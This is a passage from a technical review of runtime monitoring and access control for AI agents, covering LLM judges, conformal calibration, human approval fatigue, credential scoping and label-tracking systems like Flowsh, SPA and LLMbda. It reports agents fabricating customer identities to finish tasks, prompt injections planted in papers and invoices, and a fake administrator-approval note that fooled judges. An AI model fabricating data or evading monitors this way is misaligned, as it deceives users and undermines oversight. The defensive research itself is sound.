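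Unsafe successes most often happened because agents made up identifiers. In one run without a verifier, a customer was reluctant to share personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The test system accepted this, and the agent finished the task using an identity the customer had never given. GPT-OSS-20B made up data in 93.7% of retail runs. A rule that only requires authentication before access would not catch this, because the agent did authenticate. Sah and colleagues suggest a gate that refuses any identifier not obtained from an earlier lookup. They didn't test it, but it resembles the rule about known recipients that worked well for Kekatos and colleagues.

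Other agents kept repeating a mistake, and in 28 runs the verifier refused three proposals in a row for the same reason. The experiment then let the third proposal through so that the run could continue. This happened too rarely to affect the results much, but a real monitor must never do it, because an agent could then get any action approved by proposing it enough times. Allowing longer conversations hardly helped either, as success on retail tasks stopped improving after 30 turns.

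Dantas and colleagues hypothesize that refusals are so disruptive because models probably see few of them in training. A blocked agent therefore faces an unfamiliar situation and is more likely to make another mistake, which takes it further from anything it has seen. A model that makes errors at a rate ε per step would ordinarily make about Tε errors in T steps, but when errors compound in this way, the number can grow in proportion to T²ε. None of the studies they reviewed had tested this hypothesis.

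The study's own figures suggest that refusals alone had little effect on success, and that these agents mostly failed whether or not anything blocked them. Among runs with a verifier and no tool errors, 21.3% succeeded when there were no refusals and 18.7% succeeded when there were refusals. Runs with both refusals and tool errors did worse, with 7.7% succeeding, although harder tasks may produce more of both.

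The other two studies also make these results less discouraging. Reddy and colleagues used gates that read the facts from the database, whereas the verifier here was the same model that had proposed the action and probably shared some of its misunderstandings. Many of the gates' successes also required nothing from the agent after the refusal. On the same retail tasks, Qwen3-8B with Agent-C completed 42.1% while following the policy, although it is smaller than either model that Sah and colleagues tested. The two teams define violations differently, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the gap is far too large for 5% to be a general limit on what a monitored agent can do.

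### How good the evidence is

Dantas and colleagues used an adapted version of GRADE, a system from medicine, to rate the evidence in their review of 38 studies. Every claim starts at "High" and drops one level for each of these weaknesses it has: limitations in the studies, conflicting results, test conditions unlike real use, and imprecision, for instance because only one study supports the claim. Seven of the nine main claims ended at "Very Low", meaning the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the reported one.

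The verifier tax is one of the seven claims rated Very Low. The reviewers lowered it three levels because its main figures come from one study on one benchmark and have no confidence intervals. The claim that runtime enforcement achieves 100% conformance is also rated Very Low, because it rests on Agent-C and AgentSpec in narrow domains. The reviewers searched for studies in May 2026, so their ratings do not cover the gates study or the work on AgentDojo and STAC. Neither would change the ratings much, since each comes from a single team using existing benchmarks.

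The reviewers consider runtime monitoring the most mature way to enforce rules on agents, but they found that its guarantees cover only single steps or short sequences. They found no method that was sound, complete and scalable while also capturing what people meant and leaving the agent useful.

A Very Low rating applies to measurements, so it doesn't weaken Agent-C's soundness theorem, which holds wherever its assumptions do. Nobody can yet predict with much confidence how much work an agent would get done under such a monitor in a real company with its own tools and rules.

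## When a rule needs human or model judgement

Suppose the accounting company adds a rule that its agent must never email personal data to anyone outside an approved list. A reference monitor can look up the recipient, but there is no simple test for whether a message contains personal data. A search for names and phone numbers would miss "the bakery owner in Leeds who fell behind on payments after her operation". It is just as hard to test whether an action falls within the user's task. For such questions the company needs a judge, a person or model that decides whether the action goes ahead. Judges make mistakes, so the company can promise only a stated limit on how often violations get through.

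### Two kinds of error

A model acting as judge typically reads the proposed action and scores how likely the action is to break the rule. The monitor blocks the action if the score reaches a threshold. A miss is a violation that the monitor lets through, and a false block is a harmless action that it stops.

Suppose a million actions include 100 violations, and the judge misses 1% of violations and wrongly blocks 2% of harmless actions. On average, the judge lets one violation through and blocks about 20,000 harmless actions, so only about 1 in 200 blocked actions is a real violation. A person who spent half a minute checking each blocked action would need about 167 hours and would find a real violation roughly every hour and 40 minutes.

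Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports error rates for a deployed judge, a model that reviews Claude Code's riskier actions so that the user doesn't have to. A fast filter wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls and missed 6.6% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions. A slower stage then reasons about the flagged actions. With both stages, the false-block rate fell to 0.4%, but the miss rate rose to 17%. At those rates, the example above would have about 4,000 false blocks and 17 missed violations. The test included only 52 dangerous actions, so the true miss rate could plausibly be 10% or 30%.

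In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. One user had asked Claude to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), but that request didn't give Claude permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

### The trade-off curve

Raising the threshold reduces false blocks and increases misses. Plotting one rate against the other for every threshold gives a curve, and the company has to choose a point on it. Ray uses a classical result, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, to show how good this curve can be. Let x be everything the judge sees about an action, and let

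L(x) = P(x | violation) / P(x | harmless)

For any permitted miss rate, a rule makes the fewest false blocks if it blocks actions in descending order of L(x) until it catches enough violations. This order catches the most violations per harmless action blocked. No other rule that uses the same x can do better, even with more stages, votes or retries.

An actual judge may perform well below this limit, so combining judges can still help. Across the 23 models Ray tested, the probability that a judge scored a random violation above a random harmless action ranged from 66% to 86%, and larger models were not consistently better. Averaging the scores of three judges gave 84%, compared with 81% for the best of the three, but this difference could be due to chance.

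The other way to improve a judge is to give it more information. Ray built 123 pairs of cases in which the proposed call and the text of the instruction were identical, but the instruction came from the user in one case and from a tool's output, without the user's authorization, in the other. A judge that saw only the call could only guess. Given the context, a model with 7 billion parameters ranked the unauthorized case as riskier 97% of the time, counting ties as half, but a model with 3 billion did so only 56% of the time. But auto mode's judge did worse on dangerous actions when it could read Claude's own messages and the tools' output, so Anthropic hides both. This also stops the agent from persuading the judge to approve an action.

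### Conformal calibration

To turn a judge's scores into a guarantee, the company can use conformal calibration, a way of setting the threshold from past violations:

1. Collect n past violations and have the judge score them.
2. Choose the highest acceptable miss rate, δ.
3. Calculate k = (n + 1)δ, rounded down.
4. Use the k-th lowest score as the threshold, or block everything if k is 0.

With 99 past violations and a δ of 5%, k is 5, so the threshold is the fifth-lowest score. If the next violation could equally well have been any of the 100 (the 99 past ones and itself), its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. The judge misses it only if it scores below the threshold, which puts it in the bottom five, so the chance of a miss is at most 5%. This holds even for a poor judge, though a poor judge causes more false blocks.

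The 5% is an average over both the violations the company might have collected and those it might meet later. An unlucky collection can produce a threshold that misses more than 5%, and the judge could miss every violation of one rare type while staying within the limit overall. The guarantee also depends on somebody labelling the violations correctly. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026), a language model labelled 125 coding actions while playing three reviewers with different attitudes to risk. The three agreed only moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Human reviewers might agree more or less.

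Strict targets require many past violations. To keep the chance of any violation in a 20-step session below 5%, the company can limit the chance at each step to 0.25%, but then it needs at least 399 past violations. With fewer, k stays below 1 and the procedure blocks everything, so the guarantee holds but the agent is useless. Ray shows that calibrating on whole sessions avoids dividing the target by the number of steps, provided that future sessions resemble the recorded ones. Even then, a miss rate of one in a million would require almost a million examples.

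Ray tried the procedure on 132 instructions from AgentDojo: 97 users' tasks and 35 attackers' goals, which counted as violations. Ray used half of the violations for calibration and the rest for testing. With a 5% target, all 23 judges blocked everything because there were too few violations. With a 10% target, Google's Gemma-2-9B missed about 1% of violations but blocked 78% of harmless tasks. The judges saw only a short instruction, not the conversation around it, so these figures are weak evidence of how a judge would perform in a real deployment. They do show that when examples are scarce, meeting the guarantee can mean blocking most harmless tasks.

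An attacker breaks the assumption that future violations resemble past ones, because the attacker chooses what the judge will see. Ray added a short note claiming an administrator's approval to each of the 35 violations. With a fixed threshold of 0.5, the note raised the miss rate by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges. Gemma-2-9B's miss rate rose from 23% to 80%. The results for the other three judges, including two Claude models, were inconclusive.

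If the company knew that no attack could raise the miss rate by more than some amount η, it could calibrate to a target lower by η and keep its guarantee. But trying attacks can only show that η is at least a certain size, since a better attack might exist.

### What the agent does after a block

A judge's scores from unguarded runs can be misleading because a blocked agent may try something else. In one of Ray's theoretical examples, an agent's first proposal gets either a high or a low score. If the monitor blocks it, the agent tries again. The second proposal always gets the same low score, but it is a violation 60% of the time after a high first score and 2% after a low one. A monitor that takes the first score into account can keep the chance of a violation at 5% while blocking an average of 0.55 harmless proposals per session, compared with 1.14 for a monitor with one fixed threshold.

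Ray also ran a small agent on AgentDojo with a judge switched on. Each row covers 949 runs that included an attack:

| Judge | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 | 25.4% |
| Qwen 7B, threshold 0.7 | 12% | 30 | 24.3% |
| Qwen 3B, threshold 0.5 | 78% | 4 | 18.0% |

The smaller judge stopped most attacks by blocking most calls, including legitimate ones. In the office tasks, where no attack succeeded even without a judge, it blocked 85% of calls and reduced the share of tasks completed from 26.4% to 16.3%. The larger judge's effect on attacks could be due to chance.

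When Ray reran 389 of these cases, 34 attacks succeeded only without the smaller judge and 5 succeeded only with it. For the larger judge, the numbers were 29 and 22. Ray takes the attacks that succeeded only with a judge as proof that blocking changes what the agent does next. That is very likely true, but these counts don't prove it, because some of the differences are probably random variation. With no judge, the same 389 cases produced 45 successful attacks the first time and 38 the second.

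### Predicting violations several steps ahead

A judge can also assess whether an agent is likely to break a rule later. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a household robot that turns on the stove and then leaves the kitchen to fetch a parcel. No single step breaks the rule against leaving the stove unattended for ten minutes, but the danger grows as time passes.

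ProbGuard learns from recorded runs. It reduces each moment to a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen, and counts how often each combination, or state, follows another. In the stove example, the robot went from "stove off, in the kitchen" to "stove on" in 31 of 184 transitions, or about 17%. ProbGuard also adds one to the count of every possible transition, so that a transition missing from the records doesn't get a probability of zero. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. The probability h(s) of ever reaching the unsafe state from state s then satisfies

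h(s) = Σ P(s′ | s) h(s′)

where the sum covers every possible next state s′, and h is 1 in the unsafe state. A program called a probabilistic model checker solves these equations. If the chance of staying safe, 1 − h(s), falls below a threshold, ProbGuard either stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt.

Wang and colleagues tested it on simulated household tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o-mini:

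| Response | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Warning the agent seems a better compromise than stopping it, at least when it isn't under attack. In a driving simulator, ProbGuard warned of violations up to 38.7 seconds ahead, but only at a threshold of 0.7, where it also raised an alarm on every safe run. At a threshold of 0.3, it raised no false alarms and warned of violations between 0.01 and 15.8 seconds ahead.

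ProbGuard has a statistical bound: with enough recorded runs, its estimate of the chance of staying safe is within 0.1 of the true value with 95% confidence. This requires between 530 and about 100,000 runs for the household tasks, and a weaker version of the bound requires between 185 and 1,016 for driving. Wang and colleagues used 30 runs in each case, so the bound doesn't apply to the monitors they tested, as they acknowledge. Even with enough runs, an error of 0.1 is far too large for a company that wants to keep the chance of deleting its database below one in a million.

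The bound also assumes that the Markov chain is the right model. If the next step depends on something the yes-or-no facts leave out, such as how many warnings the robot has already ignored, collecting more runs won't correct the estimate. And because the recorded runs had no monitor, they can't show how the agent responds to warnings.

### How well people judge

Many companies rely on a person to approve risky actions, but people also miss violations and block harmless actions. Few companies measure how often this happens. Anthropic found that Claude Code's users accept 93% of permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a newer figure of 97%. Most prompts concern harmless commands, and a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them, so these rates alone don't show carelessness.

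In an experiment described in the same announcement, a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding tasks with Claude Code, and partway through each session it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. In the million-action example, reviewers like these would let through about 86 of the 100 violations.

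The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer with a live database. Anthropic was also making the case for its own product, and it gives no false-block rate for this experiment. But the gap is so large that the result probably still holds for routine prompts.

Fatigue seems to explain part of why testers approved dangerous commands. They refused about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. But even at the start they approved about five out of six, so giving reviewers more rest would not be enough.

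Turan used a simulation to show how fatigue could make more oversight less safe. The simulated reviewer catches everything for the first 25 reviews, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%. When the monitor sent 64% of actions to this reviewer, 42% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 57% when it sent every action. An attacker could exploit this by hiding one malicious request among dozens of harmless ones. As Turan says, the result follows from the assumed decline. The simulation also assumes that the reviewer starts out perfectly reliable, whereas Anthropic's testers started far below that. The general point is plausible, but the simulation doesn't justify using 64% as a target.

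*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, it attributes the problem to users switching on automatic approval, so that they no longer reviewed the agent's actions. In 31, the prompt didn't show what the command would do. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine but runs whatever the script contains.

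### Asking fewer and better questions

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested whether more informative permission prompts help. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A hidden instruction makes the agent copy the raw invoices into report.csv, and the agent then asks for permission to send it to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine, so the reviewer can recognise the problem only by knowing how the agent made the file.

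Eighty volunteers made 960 decisions using four kinds of prompt, and half of the requests were violations:

| What the prompt showed | Violations approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| Also the exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| Also the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

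Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers the relevant facts. Stating the combined effect (here, that the attachment contains raw invoice rows) may have helped further, but with 20 people per prompt, its advantage over the full log could be due to chance. Real reviewers see far fewer violations than those in the study, so they may stop reading even a good prompt. A system that writes such statements can also be wrong. When Hossain and colleagues tested the software behind the prompts separately, it detected 89% of violations.

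Showing people fewer approval prompts doesn't necessarily help them make better decisions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what they had asked for. People who reviewed every action individually blocked 60% of the overreaching actions. Another group first set their own rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They saw about 11 prompts on average instead of 18, but blocked only 40% of the overreaching actions.

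People chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so they decided little in advance. When prompted, they approved two thirds of the unrequested actions, compared with 40% in the group that reviewed each action individually. Yan's experiment doesn't explain why, but setting the rules may have made people feel already protected. Some of the unrequested actions were also arguably welcome, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, which at least 84% of people in every group approved when asked.

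A more promising approach is to save people's attention for decisions they are likely to think about. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections must reflect taste rather than safety concerns, but the higher rate suggests that people read the plans. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also lists plan review among the alternatives to approving each action, along with flagging irreversible actions and letting people modify what the agent proposes.

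Software can also settle the routine cases. *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) tracks where data came from, which reduced approval requests by a factor of 5 to 23 compared with sandboxes. When auto mode blocks an action, it gives Claude the reason and lets Claude look for a safer route. It involves the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

For the remaining questions, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes rotating reviewers between tasks, choosing reviewers with relevant expertise, and barring anyone from approving work they benefit from. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Given how Anthropic's testers performed, that advice is probably sound only if such reviews are rare and the prompt makes clear what the change would destroy.

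## Limiting what an agent can reach and what can influence it

A judge will sometimes approve a command that deletes the wrong volume. The deletion still fails if the agent's credentials don't cover that volume. Software outside the model may also block the deletion if it has recorded that the agent read an untrusted web page just before sending the command. Neither protection depends on judging the command correctly, but someone has to set both up correctly beforehand.

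### Narrower credentials

A credential's scope is everything it lets its holder do. According to Abdelwahab, a Railway account token covers every workspace the user belongs to, a workspace token covers one workspace, and a project token covers one project or a single environment in it, such as staging. PocketOS could have used a narrower token, but Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's interface didn't make the difference obvious and that the broadest token was the easiest to get.

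Credentials can also expire. Railway offers AI tools a connection that uses short-lived tokens and stores none on the developer's disk. Expiry protects well against forgotten credentials, because most of those an agent finds in old files will no longer work. It does little to stop an agent with a valid token, which can delete a volume in seconds.

A stricter arrangement keeps the credential away from the agent altogether, so the agent can't find a key in any file it can open. In SUDP, one of the systems that Zhou and Zhang survey, a separate program called a custodian holds the credentials. The user approves a standardised description of one operation, and the custodian carries out only an operation that matches it. Other systems in the survey use tokens whose permissions a holder can reduce but not expand, so an agent can pass a more limited version to a sub-agent. The cryptography ensures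 only that permissions don't grow as a token is passed on. In some of these systems, a model sets the initial permissions and may make them too broad.

A capability is a permission that a program cannot forge. It names a resource and the operations its holder may perform on it. A program running under a developer's login can ordinarily try to open anything the developer can, but in a capability system it can use only the resources that someone has given it capabilities for. A sandbox similarly limits ordinary software by showing it only selected files and network addresses.

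### Adding up the worst loss

The owner can work out how far an agent could get by searching outward from what it starts with:

1. List the credentials, files and network addresses available to the agent.
2. Add everything that these let it read or change.
3. Look for further credentials in whatever step 2 added.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing new turns up.

Let K₀ be the access the agent starts with, and let F(K) be the further credentials it can find by using K. Then

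Kᵢ₊₁ = Kᵢ ∪ F(Kᵢ)

A company has a finite number of credentials, so these sets stop growing at a final set K*. The worst loss is at most the damage from losing, corrupting or leaking everything that K* opens, minus whatever the company is certain it can restore.

Suppose the accounting company hosts its software at Railway, and an agent is fixing a bug in the staging project. The costs below are invented.

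| Resource | Cost of the worst damage | Account token | Staging project token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staging volumes | $2,000 | Reachable | Reachable |
| Production database | $400,000 | Reachable | Out of reach |
| A client's workspace | $150,000 | Reachable | Out of reach |
| Card-payment account | $50,000 | Reachable through a key in production's settings | Out of reach |
| Worst loss | | $602,000 | $2,000 |

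The account token doesn't open the payment account directly. The agent gets there in the second round of the search, after reading the key.

The worst loss with the project token depends just as much on what other credentials the agent might find. If a developer has pasted the production database's password into the staging settings, the worst loss rises from $2,000 to $402,000. If the agent runs on a laptop where somebody keeps an account token in a file, the worst loss is $602,000, whichever token the company meant the agent to use.

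The search should also cover permission to deploy code. Railway lets administrators restrict an environment so that other members can't see its settings, but those members can still deploy to it by pushing code. The deployed program presumably runs with the hidden settings, so an agent that can push code could write a program that uses them.

Separating production from staging limits what an agent can reach only if no credential works in both. Railway keeps the two in separate environments, but an account token works across environments, projects and workspaces. To keep such a token out of production, the company would have to put production in a separate account that the developers' everyday logins cannot access.

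The calculation does not depend on how often the agent misbehaves. Zhou and Zhang similarly recommend examining both what the agent did and which unauthorized effects remain possible. Step 3 is the weak point because a search for stored keys can miss one, in which case the true worst loss is higher than the calculated figure. The calculation also assumes that no software bug opens an unlisted route.

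### Agent libOS

The search describes one moment, but an agent can write itself new tools, load packaged instructions called skills, and start sub-agents. Zhang (2026), in *Agent libOS*, presents software for running such agents, built on the principle that an agent may change what it can ask for without changing what it may affect. An operation goes ahead only if all of these conditions hold:

live process ∧ capability ∧ task ceiling ∧ (policy or human approval) ∧ budget ∧ checked operation

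The capability specifies which process may do what to which resource, and it can expire or run out after a set number of uses. The task ceiling lists what the current task may affect. The budget limits quantities such as model calls and bytes written. The last condition requires the request to go through one of the system's own functions, which determine exactly which resource the request would affect before acting.

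Suppose the accounting company's agent has the capability to delete any test volume, but the ceiling for today's task covers only volume 17. The agent writes a bulk deletion tool and gives it to a sub-agent. The sub-agent can use it to delete volume 17 but not volume 18, because a sub-agent gets at most its parent's permissions, under the same ceiling or a narrower one. A reviewer's careless approval, which is often enough to allow a deletion under an ordinary permission prompt, wouldn't allow this one because approval cannot replace a missing permission.

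Leaving the list of permitted outside effects out of the ceiling imposes no restriction on them, which could surprise an owner, since an empty list forbids them all.

Zhang uses Git to explain why the check must be close to the resource. Git commands can start other programs through settings and hooks, so a filter that reads the command's text can miss what the command will do. Agent libOS instead offers a fixed set of Git operations and requires single-use approval for the destructive ones. But if the owner also lets the agent run an ordinary interpreter, a script can call Git directly with the permissions of the account it runs under.

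In 33 tasks that used scripts in place of a model, Agent libOS let through no forbidden effects and blocked none of the 119 permitted ones. When Zhang removed the rule that narrows sub-agents' permissions, one forbidden effect got through, and removing the separation between agents' storage let two through. A simple wrapper around the tools let 20 through, and a wrapper that also asked for confirmation did no better. These tests check enforcement, not how often a model misbehaves. In 12 further runs with a real model, the agent stayed within its permissions and completed the task every time.

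Zhang built both the tasks and the simple wrappers, so the removal tests are probably better evidence than the comparison. The trusted computing base is also large, since it includes the Python interpreter, the database and the host operating system. Zhang doesn't claim that Agent libOS could confine hostile programs as strictly as an operating system kernel can.

### Labels for trust and secrecy

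Restricting what an agent can reach doesn't help when its task requires the dangerous permission. The maintenance agent must be able to resize production volumes, and an attacker who plants text on a web page might influence which one it resizes. Information-flow control addresses this by labelling data with its source and permitted readers, then checking the labels before an action takes effect.

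An integrity label marks data as trusted (T) or untrusted (U). A confidentiality label lists who may read it. When an agent combines data, the result is only as trusted as the least trusted source, and only people who may read every source may read it:

T combined with U gives U

{Ana, Ben, Cal} combined with {Ben, Cal, Dee} gives {Ben, Cal}

Everything in the model's current conversation normally counts as a source, because nobody can reliably tell which parts of its input a model used. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* concludes that, for now, designers must assume a model's output carries the labels of all its inputs.

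Here is rule D (untrusted text never determines a write) applied in this way:

| Step | Label of the conversation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reads a ticket that an administrator wrote | T, staff only | |
| It enlarges volume 17, as the ticket asks | T, staff only | Allowed |
| It reads a public web page about storage errors | U, staff only | |
| It asks to delete volume 18 | U, staff only | Held for approval |

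The monitor holds the last request even if the page was harmless and the administrator's ticket had asked for the deletion. If a person approves, that one deletion goes ahead, but the conversation stays untrusted and the next write needs approval too.

Fetching a web page can leak confidential data, because the server sees the requested address and the address can contain that data. A monitor that enforces confidentiality therefore has to check requests that only read, as well as those that write.

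### Flowsh, a shell that tracks labels

Coding agents do much of their work by typing operating system commands into a shell. It is often hard to tell from a command's text what it will do, so Kim and colleagues designed Flowsh to monitor what the command does while it runs.

In their example, a user asks an agent to find research related to a confidential project and compare the two. One of the papers it downloads contains a hidden instruction to install a package called acme-compare and run it on the project's design file. The package would send the file to the attacker. Flowsh lets the agent search, download and read without interruption, and prompts the user only when the agent tries to install and run the package.

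Flowsh runs each command in a sandbox whose only connections to the rest of the machine are files and network traffic that Flowsh monitors. A small program in the Linux kernel records every file the command opens, including files that don't appear in the command's text. The command's label combines everything that could have influenced it:

label(command) = label(conversation) ⊔ label(arguments) ⊔ labels of files opened ⊔ labels of sites contacted

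The symbol ⊔ means combining labels as above. Flowsh tracks reads conservatively. It counts opening a file as reading all of it, and if the monitor loses track of a file access, Flowsh treats the command as though it might have read anything.

Flowsh first writes a command's file changes to a separate layer, not to the real files. The command can see and use these changes, but other programs can't. When the command finishes, Flowsh compares the command's final label with the rule for each changed file. For example, untrusted data may go into the working folder but not into startup scripts, which run automatically. If any change breaks a rule, the user approves or rejects all of the command's changes together, because applying only some of them could leave a file pointing to something that no longer exists.

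A network request can't be undone once a server has received it, so Flowsh checks each request first. All traffic goes through a proxy, a program between the command and the internet. In the tests, the proxy forwarded a request if everything the command had read was trusted, or if the destination was allowed to read all of it. When the proxy blocks a request, the agent receives an ID number for the blocked flow and can ask the user to allow it in a later command.

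Flowsh also stores labels with the files. If an agent saves text from a web page on Monday and a new conversation opens the file on Thursday, the text is still untrusted. Renaming the file or opening it through a shortcut doesn't remove the label, and the agent's commands cannot edit the label.

### How Flowsh performed

Kim and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol three times on each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, and on each of 17 office tasks they wrote, such as planning a week from messages and a calendar. They also wrote 19 attack cases. Once an attack's text reached the model, they let the attacker dictate everything the model did, so the results don't depend on how well the model resists attacks.

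The evaluation compared Flowsh with three sandboxes and a simpler label system. The lax sandbox allowed everything, the standard one followed Claude Code's settings, and the strict one made files read-only and allowed network access only to package repositories. The label system treated the output of every shell command as untrusted and confidential. Each system ran once with an ideal approver, who refused exactly the actions that an attack had caused, and once with no approver. The figures in brackets are approval requests per completed task.

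| Defence | Office tasks | Terminal-Bench | Office tasks, no approver | Terminal-Bench, no approver | Successful attacks, no approver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lax sandbox | 96.1% (6.7) | 77.5% (9.7) | 94.1% | 77.9% | 100% |
| Standard sandbox | 76.5% (5.7) | 64.4% (10.0) | 76.5% | 64.8% | 7.7% |
| Strict sandbox | 47.1% (0) | 1.9% (0) | 47.1% | 2.2% | 0% |
| Simple labels | 60.8% (1.8) | 67.8% (9.4) | 35.3% | 21.3% | 0% |
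| Flowsh | 88.2% (1.2) | 67.8% (0.4) | 58.8% | 61.8% | 0% |

No attack succeeded under any of the systems with the ideal approver, but this follows from how the experiment defined the approver. Real reviewers let many attacks through, especially after a long run of harmless prompts, so the number of prompts is the more useful result. In 39 of 45 attack runs, Flowsh's first request for approval was about the attack. Kim and colleagues haven't tested whether the extra information in Flowsh's prompts helps people decide.

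Without an approver, Flowsh stopped all 40 attacks that reached a model. No successes in 40 attempts would rule out only success rates above about 7%, so the argument for Flowsh depends mainly on its design, and the test checks that the software follows that design. The standard sandbox finished more of both kinds of task without an approver, but it let three attacks through.

Flowsh's safeguards mainly hinder work that involves outsiders' data. With no approver, Flowsh completed all 18 runs of office tasks that used only trusted data, but only 12 of the 33 that involved untrusted data. A company whose agents mostly read customers' emails would therefore still need people to approve some actions. Completed tasks also took 17% to 34% longer than in the lax sandbox. The team that designed Flowsh also created the office tasks and chose suitable file labels for each one, which a busy company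 might do less carefully.

### Planning before reading

Flowsh lets the model read untrusted text and then restricts what the model does. In plan-first control, the model commits to a plan before reading any untrusted text. In *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026), a model writes a complete plan for each request in a small language with six kinds of step, including tool calls, conditions and loops. Software checks the labels throughout the plan, and if they pass, another program carries out the steps exactly as written. The planning model never receives the tools' results.

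Suppose a user asks the agent to pay an invoice. The plan might be to fetch the invoice, extract the account number and send the money. A second model, which has no tools, extracts the number. If the invoice contains the sentence "also forward all emails to this address", the agent doesn't forward them, because the plan has no such step. But the account number in the invoice could still belong to an attacker. The number would keep the invoice's untrusted label, so the label check rejects the plan before the agent fetches anything.

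The check also covers data that affects whether a step runs. For example, a plan might enlarge a volume only if a web page reports a certain error. The command to enlarge the volume contains no text from the page, but the page determines whether the command runs. SPA therefore gives every step inside a condition the label of the data that the condition tests.

Results from earlier requests remain available, but the planner receives only a description of each, such as "invoice from Acme". A stored value keeps its original label when a later plan uses it, so an attacker can't get untrusted data treated as trusted by waiting for a later request.

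Girrens and Wang tested SPA on AgentDojo with GPT-5.4 nano, a small model. With the label check on, none of 949 attacks succeeded, but the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 53.0% to 29.0%. The label check ended about 53% of runs by rejecting the plan, usually because the plan passed one tool's output to another tool that required trusted input.

Most of the protection in this test came from planning first. Without the label check, only four of the 949 attacks succeeded. Adding the check stopped those four but reduced the number of completed tasks by nearly half. The test probably understates the check's value, because most of the attacks were planted instructions, which a fixed plan ignores anyway. The labels address the threat of false data, such as a wrong account number, and Girrens and Wang acknowledge that their test barely covers attacks of this kind that are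 placed in stored data.

Plan-first control suits the accounting company's routine payments better than its server maintenance. An engineer investigating a fault usually has to read the error log before knowing what to do next, but the planner in SPA can't revise a plan after seeing a result.

### Machine-checked guarantees for labels

Software that tracks labels is easy to get subtly wrong. Garby and colleagues describe a leak in CaMeL, an earlier system that tracks labels through code written by a model. If code would send an email only when a customer's balance is high, CaMeL blocks it, because the email would reveal the balance. But the code can first set a variable called "rich" to true, then use a chain of tests on the balance to determine whether a later line changes it to false. CaMeL changes the variable's label from public to private only if that line runs. When the balance is high,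 the line doesn't run, so "rich" is still labeled public and CaMeL allows the code to send the email.

LLMbda is a small programming language for agents in which every value carries a label. If a decision that depends on a secret would add a message to a public conversation with the model, LLMbda stops the program. Stopping can itself reveal which way the decision went. Leaking that one bit is usually tolerable, but CaMeL retries failed code in a loop that its label tracking doesn't cover, so an attacker could extract a whole secret one bit at a time. Garby and colleagues built an agent whose retries stay inside LLMbda. It tests its code on an artificial copy of its environment until the code works, and only then runs it on the real one.

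They proved noninterference, with an exception for whether a program finishes, and verified the proofs with the proof checker Lean. The theorem covers every program in the language, including code that a model writes while the agent is running, and it doesn't assume that the model resists manipulation. A further theorem shows that, with the same exception, secrets still can't affect public results whatever a program endorses. Endorsement is the command that declares an untrusted value acceptable.

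On AgentDojo's banking tasks, the LLMbda agent completed 75% with GPT-5.2. CaMeL completed 66.7% with its policy checks off and 37.5% with them on. Across three models, 2 of 1,296 attacks on the LLMbda agent succeeded. The theorems don't rule this out, because they guarantee protection against untrusted data only where the agent's code doesn't endorse it, or mark it as trusted. Both successes were with GPT-5.2, and Garby and colleagues didn't test that model with endorsement forbidden. Forbidding it for the other two models lowered task completion by 10 to 13 percentage points.

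The proofs also leave the owner to check that each tool's output is labeled correctly and that the right tools require trusted input. The tests used a simulated bank written in LLMbda. A real bank would need connecting software that the proofs don't cover, and a mistake in that software could lose the labels.

### When labels spread too far

Labels that can only become stricter tend to spread until the agent needs approval for nearly everything, a problem security researchers call label creep. Gregory, Domico and colleagues simulated label creep in groups of agents that pass results to one another (*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, 2026). The simulation used no language models. Each task was a random set of up to 20 tool calls, some of which depended on the results of others, and certain calls introduced a "sensitive" label. An agent that received or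 relayed sensitive data kept the label from then on.

They measured the share of calls that introduced the label or ran under it. With 4 sensitive calls out of 20, this share can't be below 20%. They compared several layouts with an ideal one, in which each agent communicates directly with exactly the agents whose results it needs. Sending everything through a central coordinator raised the share by about five percentage points, a hierarchy by about four and a ring by about three, because agents that only relayed data also picked up the label.

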